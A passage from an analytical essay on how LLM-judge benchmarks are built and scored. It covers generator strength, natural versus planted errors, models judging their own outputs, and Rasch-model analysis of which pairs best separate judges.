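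Jiang and colleagues' figures don't show how much of the 17-point gap comes from the strength of the generators, the surviving problems or the style of the code. Selection alone could produce a gap that large, as the example with 100 easy and 100 hard questions shows. Comparing the three generators on the problems that survived for all of them would remove much of this uncertainty.

### Agreement with a program's scores

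Scoring can hide or reverse the effect of generator strength. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on plans for using software tools. A generator receives a request, such as checking whether a purchase is unusual for a customer, and a list of 8 to 19 tools. It then writes the sequence of tool calls that would answer the request. Each of the 3,808 tasks has an easy, a medium and a hard wording, and the hard wordings are vaguer about what the user needs.

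Five generators wrote plans for the same tasks. Six judges scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four qualities: choosing the right tools, naming the right parameters, ordering the calls correctly and covering the whole request. A program scored the same qualities between 0 and 1 by comparing each plan with a reference plan. Agreement on each quality is 1 minus the difference between the judge's score and the program's, so a judge that gives 1 where the program gives 0.67 has an agreement of 67%.

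On hard wordings, when the judges had no reference plan, their average agreement was 69–73% for SmolLM3-3B, the smallest generator, 78–81% for GPT-5.4 and 83–85% for Llama-3.3-70B. Agreement was lowest for the smallest model's plans, which should have been the easiest to judge if strong generators' errors are harder to detect. The pattern held when the judges saw the reference plan, with agreement of 73–78% for SmolLM3-3B and 82–88% for Llama-3.3-70B.

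Part of the result is explained by the judging prompt, which instructed judges to give full marks by default and deduct only for a clear structural fault. If a judge gave every plan full marks without reading it, its agreement with the program on each plan would equal the program's score for that plan. For a plan the program scores at 0.8, for instance, agreement would be 1 − (1 − 0.8) = 80%. The judge's average agreement would therefore equal the generator's average score from the program, apart from small differences in how Verma and colleagues averaged the results.

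| Generator | Program's score = agreement from always giving full marks | Six judges, full marks by default | Six judges, half marks by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 70.6% | 76.2% |

The judges did no better on Llama-3.3-70B's plans than a judge that never read them. The judges' agreement was high because most of the plans were good.

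GPT-5.4 is the most capable of the five models in general, but it was a weak generator on this task, where the program gave its plans the second-lowest score. This makes its position less odd than it looks. The program penalizes any departure from the reference, including some that a person would accept. In a check of 120 hard tasks, a human annotator agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores overall but only 82.5% of its parameter scores, mostly because the program deducted points for extra parameters that the tools allowed.

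A fairer measure is the judges' improvement over always giving full marks, as a share of the largest improvement possible. For SmolLM3-3B, they gained 5.1 points out of a possible 34.5, or 15%. The share was 11% for Llama-3.1-8B, 7% for Qwen3-32B and about zero for Llama-3.3-70B. Among the open models, the judges therefore identified a smaller share of the faults as the generators got stronger, as Zhou and colleagues' results would predict. GPT-5.4, at 24%, doesn't fit this trend neatly. The trend is also weak evidence, because differences in averaging could shift the underlying figures by a point or more.

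Verma and colleagues also changed the default from full marks to half marks. Agreement rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B and 4.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but by no more than 1 point for the other three. This narrowed the gap in agreement between Llama-3.3-70B and SmolLM3-3B from 13.7 points to 8.5. They conclude that the original default gave too much credit to faulty plans from weak generators. However, the judges may not have become more perceptive, since half marks are also a better blind guess for partly correct plans, which weak generators probably write more often.

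Finally, Verma and colleagues excluded outputs that didn't contain a readable list of tool calls, which removed 13% of SmolLM3-3B's hard-wording outputs but about 1% of Llama-3.3-70B's. The excluded outputs were presumably the easiest failures to recognize. If they had been included and the judges and the program had agreed on all of them, agreement on SmolLM3-3B's outputs would have been about 74.5% instead of 70.6%.

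### How accuracy can rise while errors get harder to catch

The same reversal can occur with plain correct-or-incorrect verdicts. Let π be the share of a generator's responses that are correct. A verifier's accuracy on single responses is then

π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR.

A stronger generator has a higher π, which gives more weight to TPR. Verifiers usually accept correct responses more reliably than they reject wrong ones, so this raises their accuracy. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct responses from both a weak and a strong generator but catches only half as large a share of the strong one's errors:

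| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses (π) | 30% | 90% |
| TPR | 95% | 95% |
| TNR | 60% | 30% |
| Accuracy on single responses | 70.5% | 88.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 62.5% |

Out of 100 responses from the weak generator, 70 are wrong, and the verifier accepts 28 of them. Out of 100 from the strong generator, only 10 are wrong, and the verifier accepts 7 of them, which lowers its accuracy by just 7 points. The verifier's accuracy is 18 points higher on the strong generator's responses, but its balanced accuracy is 15 points lower. Its expected score on pairs is also 15 points lower if ties are broken at random, because it then equals balanced accuracy.

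In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy because the proportion of correct responses doesn't affect it. In one example, two judges looked for policy violations in a set where 8.3% of responses had one. The judge that found 57% of the violations had higher ordinary accuracy than the one that found 76%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the many harmless responses. The second judge had higher balanced accuracy, at 81% to 75%. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best one for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest ordinary accuracy.

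Balanced accuracy still depends on the generator. Collot and colleagues are right that TPR and TNR stay the same when a test set contains more or fewer responses of the same kind. But a new generator supplies different wrong responses, and the verifier may reject a different share of them. Balanced accuracy measured on GPT-4o's responses therefore doesn't tell developers how well the verifier will do on responses from a stronger model.

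Showing a judge one response at a time also changes the difficulty directly. Jiang and colleagues had ten judges score each program separately from 1 to 5, then compared the two scores in each pair. Between 37% and 60% of pairs ended in ties. QwQ-32B scored the working program higher in 46.1% of pairs and the faulty one higher in 7.3%, and tied the rest. Breaking the ties at random would give it 69.4% accuracy, but it reached about 75% when it read both programs together. Anyone who compared one generator's results on single responses with another's on pairs would mistake this difference for an effect of the generators.

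### A design that would isolate the generator

A study that isolated the effect of generator strength would start from one set of questions with carefully checked answers. Several generators would answer each question repeatedly, and the study would keep only the questions on which every generator produced at least one correct and one wrong response. Zhou and colleagues matched their questions in a similar way, though separately for correct and wrong responses. Every generator would contribute the same number of pairs per question, so that none supplied most of the pairs for the easy or hard questions.

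Both responses in a pair would come from the same generator, so that the judge couldn't recognize the better model's writing. Generators would still differ in how readable their responses are. The researchers could have another model rewrite every response in a common format, check that the rewriting had neither fixed nor added errors, and test the judges on both versions. If a strong generator's errors were hard to catch only in their original form, the cause would be the presentation.

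Measuring the remaining stylistic cues would also help. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tried to predict the labels in five public test sets for judges using only the surface form of the responses. Predictions based on both responses matched 55% to 67% of the labels. Controlling a single feature can create a new cue. In RewardBench's length control, the chosen response is never longer than the rejected one, so picking the shorter response was right on 59.7% of pairs. Running such a predictor on each generator's pairs would show whether surface form predicts the labels better in one set than in another.

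The judges should come from outside the generators' model families and use the same prompt throughout. The study would report TPR and TNR on single responses as well as accuracy on pairs, because changes in the two rates can cancel out in pair accuracy. People would also need to check the labels, especially when a strong generator is marked wrong on an easy question. Such errors are rare, so grading mistakes are most likely to outnumber real errors there.

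No published benchmark combines all of these controls, but parts of the design are already in use. *RankJudge* (2026), for instance, reran its pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 instead of GPT-5.5 as the generator and kept the source documents, prompts, quality checks and panel of 21 judges the same.

The main obstacle is that a strong generator's errors take many attempts to find. A model with a 99% pass rate on a question needs 100 attempts on average to produce one wrong response, and a model with a 99.9% pass rate needs 1,000. Limiting the study to questions that are hard for the strongest generator would reduce the number of attempts, but the weakest generators would then rarely produce a correct response. A wider range of strength therefore leaves fewer questions that all the generators can share. The study would also need generators from several families at each level of strength, because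 two models with the same pass rate can differ as much as Claude and Gemini seem to in CodeJudgeBench.

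## Natural and planted errors, and how a model judges pairs it wrote

Collecting natural errors from strong generators takes many attempts, so some benchmark builders ask a model to write a wrong response on purpose. They then know which response in the pair contains the error, and often which line it is on, so they don't have to label the pair separately. They can also choose what kind of error to plant.

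Planting errors has two weaknesses. A model told to make a mistake may make different mistakes from the ones it makes by accident, so a judge's score on planted errors may poorly predict its performance in use. And if the wrong response is a copy of the correct one with a single change, a judge that sees both can find the error by comparing the texts.

### Choosing the kind of error

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses planted errors to test judges that score a math solution step by step. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions to contain a particular fault, such as a false statement, a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 cases in nine categories, one of which contains only correct solutions. A judge reads one solution at a time, so it can't find the edit by comparing the solution with the original.

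Choosing the faults lets researchers see which ones a judge misses. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best of the step-scoring reward models, scored 73.7 out of 100 on false statements but 60.3 on missing conditions. People scored 84.8 and 81.6, respectively. The model's lower score on missing conditions is consistent with the earlier evidence that omissions are hard to notice. The model scored lowest on redundant steps, at 50.4. Redundant steps aren't wrong, though, so that score may partly reflect a different standard for what deserves a penalty.

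Planting errors doesn't make the labels certain. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found that just over 92% of the modifications were correct and reasonable. If that sample is representative, up to about 500 of the 6,216 cases contain a faulty modification. For instance, GPT-4o may have changed a step without making it wrong.

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 pairs that combines natural and planted errors. The pairs contain answers and summaries based on supplied documents. Some pairs match a good model response with a clearly worse one, based on existing human ratings. For others, a language model wrote a deliberately unfaithful answer or altered a good one, for example by leaving out material the answer should have included.

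The results don't show that either natural or planted errors are always easier to catch. OpenAI's o1 picked the more faithful response in both presentation orders on 84.4% of question-answering pairs, many of which contain planted errors, but on only 59.2% of summary pairs, where all the errors are natural. The documents behind the summaries are about four times as long, though, which could explain much of the gap. On completeness, o1 did better on summary pairs, which again had only natural errors, scoring 63.7% compared with 48.4% on question-answering pairs, some of which had planted errors.

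Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their verdicts and check whether each judge had used the right criterion. Accuracy was about 20 points lower on average when the criterion had to be right as well as the verdict. Evidently, a judge can fairly often pick the better response without finding what is wrong with the other one.

### Whether planted errors are easier to catch

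Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones because builders plant the failures they already know about. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited a commercial system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers with low confidence scores. To test its checks, they took correct answers and planted the failures that each check was built to catch. On GPT-5.1's real answers to 1,534 benchmark questions, the system's overall score would rank a right answer above a wrong one only about 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. The failure they consider most serious is a valid query that answers a different question from the one the user asked, followed by correct arithmetic.

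*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested automated peer reviewers on both planted and natural errors. Language models inserted 1,164 contradictions into published AI papers, and the study's own reviewing system found more than 70% of those that affected a paper's main claims. On papers that had been withdrawn because of real mistakes, it raised a concern similar to the authors' stated reason only 26% of the time. All the other systems also did worse on the real mistakes than on the planted ones.

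Some of that difference comes from the papers, because the withdrawn ones were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics, while the reviewing systems were designed for machine learning. Some withdrawal notices were also too vague to match against a review. But the planted contradictions also contained clues, since people who read a sample of 50 found that 34% didn't fit the sentences around them. Teo and colleagues also point out that a reviewer with internet access could find the original paper and compare it with the altered one.

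Builders can make planted errors harder to find, but it takes work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first attempt was so easy that models saturated the benchmark immediately, and good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses planted errors at three levels of severity, from subtle to blatant. It notes that its error types may not match the distribution of natural errors, and that a "subtle" citation error may not be as hard to find as a "subtle" mathematical one.

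Planted errors can be harder to find than natural ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Paid programmers inserted the first set and were told to check that a critic model missed each bug at least once in three tries. The second set contained natural bugs that a human rater had already caught. People found the inserted bugs harder to spot.

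How the bugs were chosen explains that result at least as well as where they came from. The programmers looked for bugs that a critic would miss, while every natural bug in the comparison was one that a person had found. Natural bugs that reviewers had overlooked might have been harder than either set. So whether an error is planted or natural doesn't predict its difficulty by itself, and benchmark builders need to report how they chose the errors as well as where the errors came from.

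Planted errors may not be a good substitute for natural ones even when they look exactly the same. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes training models on about 100,000 incorrect steps. The program that inserted these errors could reproduce nearly all of the models' natural errors, often word for word, but the models did not learn to correct themselves. The experiment concerns training rather than judging, but it suggests that a model may treat a wrong step differently depending on whether it made the mistake itself.

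### RankJudge's construction

*RankJudge*, released in May 2026, addresses both lone edits and judges that are right for the wrong reason. It uses multi-turn conversations instead of single responses. Each pair contains two conversations between a user and an assistant about the same machine-learning papers, biomedical research or company filings. One conversation has a single flaw in one turn.

The flaw belongs to one of seven types:

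- contradicting an earlier turn
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a disorganized response
- inventing an answer that the documents don't contain
- forgetting an instruction the user gave earlier
- guessing what an ambiguous question means instead of asking
- refusing a question that the documents answer

GPT-5.5 writes the two conversations separately, so they differ throughout and a judge can't find the flaw by looking for a single changed passage. Both conversations include a situation in which the flaw could occur. For example, if the flaw is an invented answer, the user in both conversations asks something the documents don't cover. The assistant admits that it lacks the information in the better conversation and makes something up in the worse one. If only the worse conversation included such a question, a judge could pick it out from the user's questions alone.

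The pipeline has five steps, including three automated checks:

1. GPT-5.5 plans each conversation turn by turn. The plan for the worse one specifies which turn will have the flaw and what form it will take.
2. The coherence check rejects plans that conflict with the documents or the intended flaw.
3. GPT-5.5 writes both conversations from the plans. The flawed turn has to match the other turns in tone and length.
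4. The adherence check confirms that the flaw appears in the planned turn and that neither conversation has any other clear failure.
5. The grounding check extracts every factual claim the assistant makes and compares it with the documents. Outside the flawed turn, the documents must support every claim.

GPT-5.5 also checks the pairs. This is somewhat circular, but the checker is given the intended flaw and its location, while a judge has to find both. Of 1,200 generated pairs, 821 passed all three checks.

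The checks change the mix of flaws. GPT-5.5 wrote 174 pairs with a disorganized answer and 171 with an unnecessary refusal. After filtering, 30 of the disorganized pairs and 140 of the refusal pairs remained. A refusal is easy to confirm, but a disorganized answer contains the same facts as a good one in a worse order. The adherence check rejected 130 of the disorganized pairs, mostly because the answers seemed clear enough. Subtle flaws are therefore probably rarer in the benchmark than in the generator's output.

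The authors reviewed 120 pairs by hand and judged 17 faulty or ambiguous, for example because a conversation had a second flaw or because the flaw fitted more than one type. About one pair in seven therefore had a questionable label even after three checks. The authors removed those 17, another 118 that every judge got right or every judge got wrong, and the 34 that judges found hardest, which left 652.

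In *RankJudge*, a judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. For a pair of five-turn conversations, a random guess has a 1 in 70 chance of being right (2 × 5 × 7), compared with 1 in 2 for an ordinary pair. The strict rule spreads the judges' scores further apart but hardly changes their order. The ranking without the requirement to name the flaw type has a Spearman correlation of 0.968 with the full ranking.

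### Two generator swaps

JudgeBench and *RankJudge* each repeat their pipeline with a second generator and compare how the two generators score as judges. The results suggest opposite conclusions.

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from GPT-4o's natural errors. When they replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude's score as a judge fell by 19.5 points and GPT-4o took the lead:

| Who wrote the pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
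|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (350 pairs) | 64.3% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (270 pairs) | 44.8% | 53.9% |

The standard error of each change is about 4 points, so GPT-4o's drop of 2.7 points could easily be due to chance in sampling, but Claude's drop is far too large for chance to explain.

The second set also has a larger share of knowledge questions, 57% compared with 44% in the original, and both judges did worse on these. But if each judge had kept its original score in every category, the new mix would have lowered Claude's overall score by only 0.5 points and GPT-4o's by only 1.2.

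Two things could have lowered Claude's score. Claude's pairs may be harder for every judge, or Claude may be especially bad at judging its own. A rough calculation can separate them. Suppose that writing the pairs costs either model the same penalty, p, when it judges them, and let A be Claude's lead over GPT-4o without any penalty. Claude's lead is then A + p on GPT-4o's pairs and A − p on its own:

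A + p = 64.3 − 56.6 = 7.7

A − p = 44.8 − 53.9 = −9.1

This gives p = 8.4 and A = −0.7. The remaining 11.1 points of Claude's drop would come from its pairs being harder in general. GPT-4o's score hardly changed because the harder pairs lowered it by nearly as much as no longer judging its own pairs raised it.

The split depends on the assumption that both models have the same penalty on their own pairs. If GPT-4o had no penalty, Claude's pairs would be only 2.7 points harder and Claude's penalty would be 16.8 points. Either way, the two penalties add up to 16.8 points. Tan and colleagues conclude that Claude is the stronger reasoner and so writes pairs that are harder to tell apart. The calculation supports the claim that Claude's pairs are harder if the penalties are similar, but it also suggests that the two models were about equally good judges.

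In *RankJudge*, each of the two generators ranked higher as a judge on pairs it had written than on pairs the other had written. On the published pairs, which GPT-5.5 wrote, GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.979. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on both sets, although it wrote neither.

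The exact ranks are uncertain because the second set has only 107 usable pairs. In the published ranking, the judges in third to seventh place are within 53 rating points of each other, and the 95% interval for each is about ±50 points even with 652 pairs. GPT-5.5 could therefore have placed anywhere in that group by chance. The rise of Opus 4.7 is harder to attribute to chance, since 214 points separated eleventh place from third.

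*RankJudge* calls this self-preference, but that term usually means a model's liking for its own style, which wouldn't help here because the same model wrote both conversations in every pair. The generator was apparently better at finding the flaw or naming its type in pairs it wrote.

### Why being the generator helps in one case and hurts in the other

The most likely reason is that JudgeBench uses natural errors and RankJudge uses planted ones. A wrong answer in JudgeBench is a mistake that the generator made while trying to answer correctly. If the mistake came from a false belief or a tendency to overlook a certain case, the same model will often have that belief or tendency when it judges. In RankJudge, the generator was given a description of a flaw type, such as "evasion", and wrote an example of it. When the same model later judges the pair, the example is likely to match its idea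 of what counts as evasion, because that idea shaped the example.

This is an inference from the two designs, and neither study tests it. The benchmarks also differ in their models, tasks and scoring. A judge often has to solve a hard problem to evaluate a JudgeBench pair, whereas it can find most flaws in *RankJudge* by comparing the conversation with the documents or with earlier turns.

The way each pipeline selects its pairs could also contribute. JudgeBench keeps questions on which the generator is unreliable, which puts that model at a disadvantage as a judge. RankJudge keeps pairs in which GPT-5.5 confirms the intended flaw, which should favor GPT-5.5 as a judge. But only the generator changed in the second run, so GPT-5.5 apparently still did the checking when it fell to seventh place. Its advantage on the published pairs must then have come largely from writing them.

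Researchers could test this explanation directly by having one model answer each question in a set many times and collecting its natural errors. They would then have the model plant errors in its own correct answers to those questions. If the explanation is right, the model should reject fewer of its natural errors and more of its planted errors than an equally capable judge does.

### How models judge their own mistakes

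The half of the explanation that concerns natural errors has better evidence. *Verification Mirage*, from May 2026, examined six open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. The analysis accounted for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges in general accepted each model's errors.

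All six models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than comparable wrong answers from other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepts half of those from other models, these ratios mean that it accepts 70% to 90% of its own.

One possible cause is that the models recognized and trusted their own wording, or were swayed by seeing a proposed answer. To test the effect of seeing the answer, the researchers hid it and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. The models were mostly repeating a mistake about the image, as the explanation for JudgeBench would predict. These are small models on a visual task, though, and frontier models judging text may repeat their mistakes less often.

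Lu and colleagues tested models as checkers of answers to text-based tasks, using answers from three sources: the model itself, other models in its family, and models from other families. They measured how much a checker helps by its "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. For example, if 60% of all answers are correct and 81% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 21 points.

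Gains were smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from other families. Better problem-solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own families, but slightly fewer from other families. Training Qwen models to reason similarly made them more useful for checking other families' answers and more lenient toward their own wrong ones.

Generator strength, rather than self-leniency, may explain part of this pattern. When a strong model checks its own answers, it encounters only a strong generator's errors, which Zhou and colleagues found hard for nearly every verifier to detect. When it checks answers from other model families, the average includes errors from much weaker models. *Verification Mirage* separates these effects, so its odds ratios are better evidence that models are specifically lenient toward their own mistakes.

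Lu and colleagues also found a reason why self-checking adds so little for newer models. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A wrong answer from Qwen3 has usually survived at least one attempt by Qwen3 to check it, so another check by the same model is likely to miss the error too. Planted errors haven't survived such a check, since they are deliberate.

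The penalty for judging one's own natural errors could therefore be larger for reasoning models than it was for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the best current judges make few errors on JudgeBench-style pairs, which limits how large a penalty can be measured on them.

### Keeping the generator from distorting the ranking

The simplest remedy is to leave the generator out of the ranking of judges. In *RankJudge*, removing GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.917 to 0.979. But builders usually choose one of the strongest models as the generator, so the ranking often omits a model whose score people most want to know.

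Leaving out one model as a judge may not be enough if its relatives share its mistakes. The 19 remaining judges in *RankJudge* included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With 19 judges, a correlation of 0.979 means that none moved more than four places, so any advantage for relatives was modest. But *RankJudge* uses planted errors. Lu and colleagues found that models tend to accept wrong answers from their own family, and this could have a larger effect when the errors are natural.

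Using several generators keeps every model in the ranking and reduces the effect of the penalty a model faces when judging its own pairs. If five generators supply equal numbers of pairs, and each scores 8 points lower on its own pairs, its overall score drops by only 1.6 points. Both responses in a pair should still come from the same generator, or style differences will return. Using several generators helps less when some belong to the same family, because a judge from that family may be at a disadvantage on a large part of the benchmark.

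Reporting scores separately for each generator is more informative than either remedy and can be combined with both. Readers can see whether a judge does unusually well or badly on its own pairs, and can compare two judges on only the pairs that neither wrote. Judges that generated none of the pairs are particularly useful because their scores can't include a penalty for judging their own work. Apart from any family effect, a difference in their scores between two generators' sets therefore reflects the pairs themselves.

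The main drawback is the number of pairs required. With about 300 pairs per generator, the difference between a judge's scores on two sets has a standard error of about 4 points, so an 8-point penalty is barely detectable. A benchmark with five generators would need around 1,500 pairs, over four times as many as JudgeBench has.

When a benchmark uses a single generator and also ranks it as a judge, the kind of error, natural or planted, suggests whether that model's score is too high or too low. GPT-4o's 56.6% on JudgeBench probably understates its ability compared with other judges, and GPT-5.5's second place in *RankJudge* probably overstates GPT-5.5's.

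## When harder pairs separate judges better and when they do not

Benchmark builders use strong generators to get hard pairs, because easy pairs stop separating good judges from poor ones. But a pair can also be so hard that good and poor judges do equally badly on it. Difficulty is therefore different from discrimination, which is how well a pair or a whole benchmark separates better judges from worse ones.

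### Ability, difficulty and information

The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, relates the two. It gives each judge an ability θ and each pair a difficulty b. The chance of a correct verdict depends only on the gap between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A judge whose ability equals the pair's difficulty is right half the time. If its ability is 2 units higher, it is right 88% of the time.

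A verdict's information is how much it adds to an estimate of the judge's ability. In this model, it equals P × (1 − P), which peaks at 0.25 when P is 50% and falls to 0.0475 when P is 95% or 5%. About five verdicts at either of those extremes therefore add as much as one verdict on a pair the judge gets right half the time. Pairs that every judge gets right, or every judge gets wrong, don't help rank the judges, so *RankJudge* drops them.

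A single ability score per judge only partly predicts which verdicts will be correct. Stanford's AIMS Lab fitted a version of the Rasch model, which gives each judge one such score, to 2,897 verdicts by 19 judges on the 350 pairs from Tan and colleagues. On verdicts held out from the fit, the model gave a correct verdict a higher predicted chance of being correct than an incorrect one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the remaining error is probably due to judges having different strengths. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 9 points on math but trailed it by 12 on knowledge.

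### Guessing makes very hard pairs less useful

The basic Rasch model assumes that a judge facing an impossible pair is always wrong. In a pairwise test with no ties, a judge that can't tell the responses apart can still guess, and it will be right half the time. Write σ for the Rasch probability, and suppose that the judge knows the answer with probability σ and otherwise flips a coin. Its chance of a correct verdict is then

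P = ½ + ½σ.

The information in a verdict is the squared slope of this curve divided by P(1 − P). The slope is ½σ(1 − σ) and P(1 − P) is ¼(1 + σ)(1 − σ), so the information is

σ²(1 − σ) / (1 + σ).

This is largest when σ² + σ = 1, which gives σ = 0.618 and P = 81%. With guessing, the most useful pairs are those that a judge gets right about four times in five. The table gives the information at each gap as a share of its peak:

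| Ability minus difficulty | Correct, no guessing | Information | Correct, with guessing | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 18% | 52% | 2% |
| −2 | 12% | 42% | 56% | 12% |
| −1 | 27% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 75% | 92% |
| 1 | 73% | 79% | 87% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 42% | 94% | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 18% | 98% | 24% |

Without guessing, a pair that is 2 units too hard is as useful as one that is 2 units too easy. With guessing, the hard pair is less than a quarter as useful as the easy one, because most correct verdicts on it are luck. Guessing also lowers the maximum information per pair from 0.25 to 0.09, so a pairwise test needs nearly three times as many pairs for the same precision.

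A benchmark can avoid much of this loss by making guesses less likely to succeed. In *RankJudge*, for example, a random guess has only about a 1 in 70 chance of being right. Its 21 judges span nearly 1,200 Elo points, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so on any given pair the best judge's odds of being right are about 1,000 times the worst judge's.

### Where harder pairs helped

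Tan and colleagues present JudgeBench as harder than earlier benchmarks and good at separating judges. Five judges given the same prompt scored from 33% (Haiku, the smaller Claude model) to 64% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on it, a spread of 31 points. By then, the best judges had reached 97% on the math and code pairs in RewardBench, which left little room to separate them.

The scores of five judges spanned 31 points on JudgeBench and 33 points on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, which are a year older. JudgeBench also penalizes verdicts that change when the two responses are swapped, so some of its 31 points reflect consistency rather than the ability to find errors. Five reward models, whose scores don't depend on order, all fell between 59% and 64% on JudgeBench's pairs. Tan and colleagues attribute this narrow range to similar training data.

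Newer judges provide better evidence for JudgeBench. *Reliability without Validity* scores 21 judges on three benchmarks using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the labels beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Seven of the judges from Google and Anthropic scored as follows:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
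|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.879 | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.898 | 0.841 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.484 | 0.871 | 0.782 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 | 0.873 | 0.653 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 | 0.886 | 0.633 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.447 | 0.830 | 0.603 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.817 | 0.578 |
| **Highest minus lowest** | **0.076** | **0.081** | **0.297** |

These judges' scores are spread almost four times as widely on JudgeBench as on either RewardBench or MT-Bench. On RewardBench, most of them score close to the ceiling, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores higher than the newer Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, the spread is narrow because the labels are human preferences, which even a very good judge can't fully match. No judge scores much above 0.5 there, even though the questions aren't especially hard to judge. Low scores on a benchmark may therefore reflect unpredictable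 labels rather than pairs that demand more skill.

### Where harder pairs did worse

On CodeJudgeBench, the pairs from the generator that was hardest to judge separated the judges least. The 12 judges that Jiang and colleagues compared found Gemini-2.5-Pro's code-generation pairs the hardest on average and Claude-3.7-Sonnet's the easiest. The standard deviations in the table measure how far the judges' scores typically lie from their mean:

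| Generator | Lowest and highest judge | Spread | Standard deviation, 12 judges | Standard deviation without Skywork-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 56.3%–72.9% | 16.6 points | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 61.7%–82.8% | 21.0 points | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 57.7%–90.5% | 32.8 points | 9.0 | 6.2 |

The spread in judges' scores is widest on Claude's pairs, largely because Skywork-Critic-70B scored 57.7% on them while every other judge scored at least 73%. Without that judge, the spread falls to 17.4 points, about the same as on Gemini-2.5-Pro's pairs. The standard deviation, which is less sensitive to a single judge, is still lowest for Gemini-2.5-Pro's pairs. Most judges scored close to 60% on those pairs, and the guessing model predicts that a verdict carries little information at that accuracy.

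Judges' scores were also more spread out on Claude's pairs in a separate test that didn't include Skywork-Critic. Jiang and colleagues had 17 judges compare each correct program with every incorrect program for the same problem, and gave credit only if the judge picked the correct program every time. Scores ranged from 21.5% to 44.3% on Gemini-2.5-Pro's programs and from 46.0% to 81.9% on Claude's.

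Which set separates judges better depends on the judges being compared. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, beat the smaller DeepCoder-14B by 12 points on Claude's pairs but only 5 on Gemini-2.5-Pro's. QwQ-32B scored about the same as Claude-4-Sonnet on Claude's pairs (88.2% to 87.4%) but nearly 8 points lower on Gemini-2.5-Pro's. Claude's pairs, which were easier, better separated the middle judges from the bottom ones, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's better separated the top from the middle. The Rasch model predicts this pattern, although Claude-4-Sonnet may also have lost points on Claude's pairs because models tend to miss errors made by models in their own family.

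### Strong generators and the gap between verifiers

Zhou and colleagues studied the same question with verifiers, comparing GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B. They used each to filter responses to math problems and measured how much the share of correct responses rose. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the generators got stronger. It was also small on the easiest and hardest problems.

Part of this comes from how they measured the gain. If a generator is right 95% of the time, even a perfect verifier can add only 5 points, so two verifiers can't differ by more than that unless one lowers accuracy. But the shares of wrong responses that the two verifiers rejected also became more similar, as GPT-4o's rate fell with stronger generators until it was not far above Qwen2.5-7B's. In terms of the Rasch model, the strong generators' errors had become too hard for both verifiers.

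Zhou and colleagues also compared all 15 verifiers' balanced accuracy with their ability to solve the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, which the average model solved 40–50% of the time, the correlation was above 0.9. On hard math problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, even for the strongest solvers. On hard reasoning questions, the two were nearly unrelated. Easy problems still separated the best verifiers, because small differences in solving ability near the top went with large differences in balanced accuracy.

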